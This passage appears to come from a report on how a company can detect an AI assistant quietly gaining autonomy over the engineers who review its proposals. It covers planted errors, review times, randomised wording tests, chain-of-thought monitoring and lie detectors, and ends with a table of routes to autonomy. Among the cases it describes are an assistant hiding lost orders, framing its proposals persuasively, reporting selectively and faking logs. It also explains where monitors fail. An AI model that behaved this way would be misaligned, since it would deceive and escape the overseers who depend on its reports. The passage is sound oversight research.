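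That assumption is the method's weak point. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners reported that some images looked artificial and that others showed weapons where a terrorist would not put them because they would be too easy to find. Detection also depends on the size of the error. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 55% of four-point errors, and 44% of errors overall. They also wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

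To estimate one person's catch rate to within ten percentage points, the company needs about 95 planted errors if the true rate is 44%. At one planted error in every 50 proposals, that means 4,750 proposals, so measuring a whole team may be more practical. Planting errors is also riskier in the strict case, because an engineer who types commands herself could carry out a planted mistake. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, software made sure that nothing dangerous ran. In the strict case, the company would have to intercept the mistake first or plant only harmless errors.

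Data on review time is easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when proposals are more complicated. They also suggest tracking whether the engineer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. These are useful early warnings, but an expert may recognise a familiar repair in ten seconds, and a tired person may look at a page for five minutes without taking it in.

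Another method is to have the engineer write down her own view before she sees the assistant's. She is then less likely to anchor on its diagnosis, and she may think of an option it left out, such as rewriting the query. Comparing her first view with her final decision also shows how often the assistant changes her mind, but not whether the change was for the better. And after a year of reading the assistant's diagnoses, her own first thought may be a restart too. Writing down her view also uses up much of the time the assistant saves, so the company might ask for it on only a random 5% of proposals.

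All of these checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. That would be unfair to people whose attention has declined because of how the company designed their job. It would also make the data less reliable, because people would have a reason to aim for the measure (Goodhart's law). If the company rewards long reviews, engineers can leave the page open without reading it, and if it rewards refusals, they can refuse harmless proposals. Counting false alarms as well as caught errors makes the measure harder to game. Mitchell and colleagues also propose responding to a missed planted error with a break or a change of task instead of a reprimand, which would help too.

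### Randomly varying the presentation

The company can test whether framing sways its own engineers by running the earlier experiment during normal work, with randomly assigned wordings of the same facts.

Suppose engineers approve 60% of maintenance plans when the wording is plain, which is close to the rate for plans in Claude Code. The company wants to know whether the assistant's own wording raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference by the usual 5% standard, it needs

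(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

plans with each wording, or about 700 in total. A team that reviews 20 plans a day would finish in seven weeks. If the engineers approved 212 plans with plain wording and 247 with the assistant's, the difference would be ten percentage points, with a plausible range from about 3 to 17. Wording alone would then have settled roughly one decision in ten, or more if it also turned some approvals into refusals.

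The company can reverse the order in which two repairs appear in the same 700 plans, or change which repair goes ahead if the engineer rejects the proposal. Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments in their debates to cancel out any advantage from position, as did Carro and colleagues. The company could use the same swap to measure that advantage. To detect self-fulfilling forecasts, it could withhold some at random and compare the outcomes, though withholding a warning could do harm.

 

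Small effects take many prompts to detect. Detecting a rise from 97% to 98% in the approval rate for routine permission prompts would take about 3,800 prompts with each wording. Comparing versions also cannot reveal a problem that they all share, such as a missing option or a false number. Someone has to check that the versions state the same facts. The company should also tell its engineers that it runs such tests, even if it does not say when.

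### Reading a model's reasoning or internal states

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company may be able to read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The reasoning might show, for instance, that the assistant noticed the lost orders and decided to leave them out. Unlike a confession, it can also reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

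A model's reasoning does not always mention what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of cases where models had followed a misleading hint, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested three lie detectors that use a model's internal calculations or the probabilities it gives to its answers. Typical accuracy was 81% to 85% on models that had been told to lie, but only 50% to 65% on models that had been trained to lie (guessing would score 50%). An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 82% on the trained models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. For now, these methods can suggest which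 reports to audit, but a clean result is not a good reason to skip an audit.

### Matching methods to routes

| Route to more autonomy | Methods most likely to reveal it | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Planted errors in proposals, with review times and disagreement rates as early warnings | Real errors that are harder to spot than the planted ones |
| Approvals read too widely | Comparing the log with what the engineer approved | Steps that are acceptable separately but not together |
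| Choice of proposals | Independent alternatives; recording a view before seeing the advice | Options that nobody thinks of |
| Framing and persuasion | Randomly varied wording, order and default | Anything that all the versions have in common |
| Selective reporting and overclaims | Comparing reports with logs; required contents; planted defects; repeating the analysis | Faked logs, and harm that nobody measured |
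| Choice of tests and cases | Test conditions fixed in advance; independent tests; tasks that the company picks at random | Conditions that the company did not foresee |
| Self-fulfilling predictions | Withholding some forecasts at random; independent forecasts | Effects on rare events, which leave too few cases to compare |
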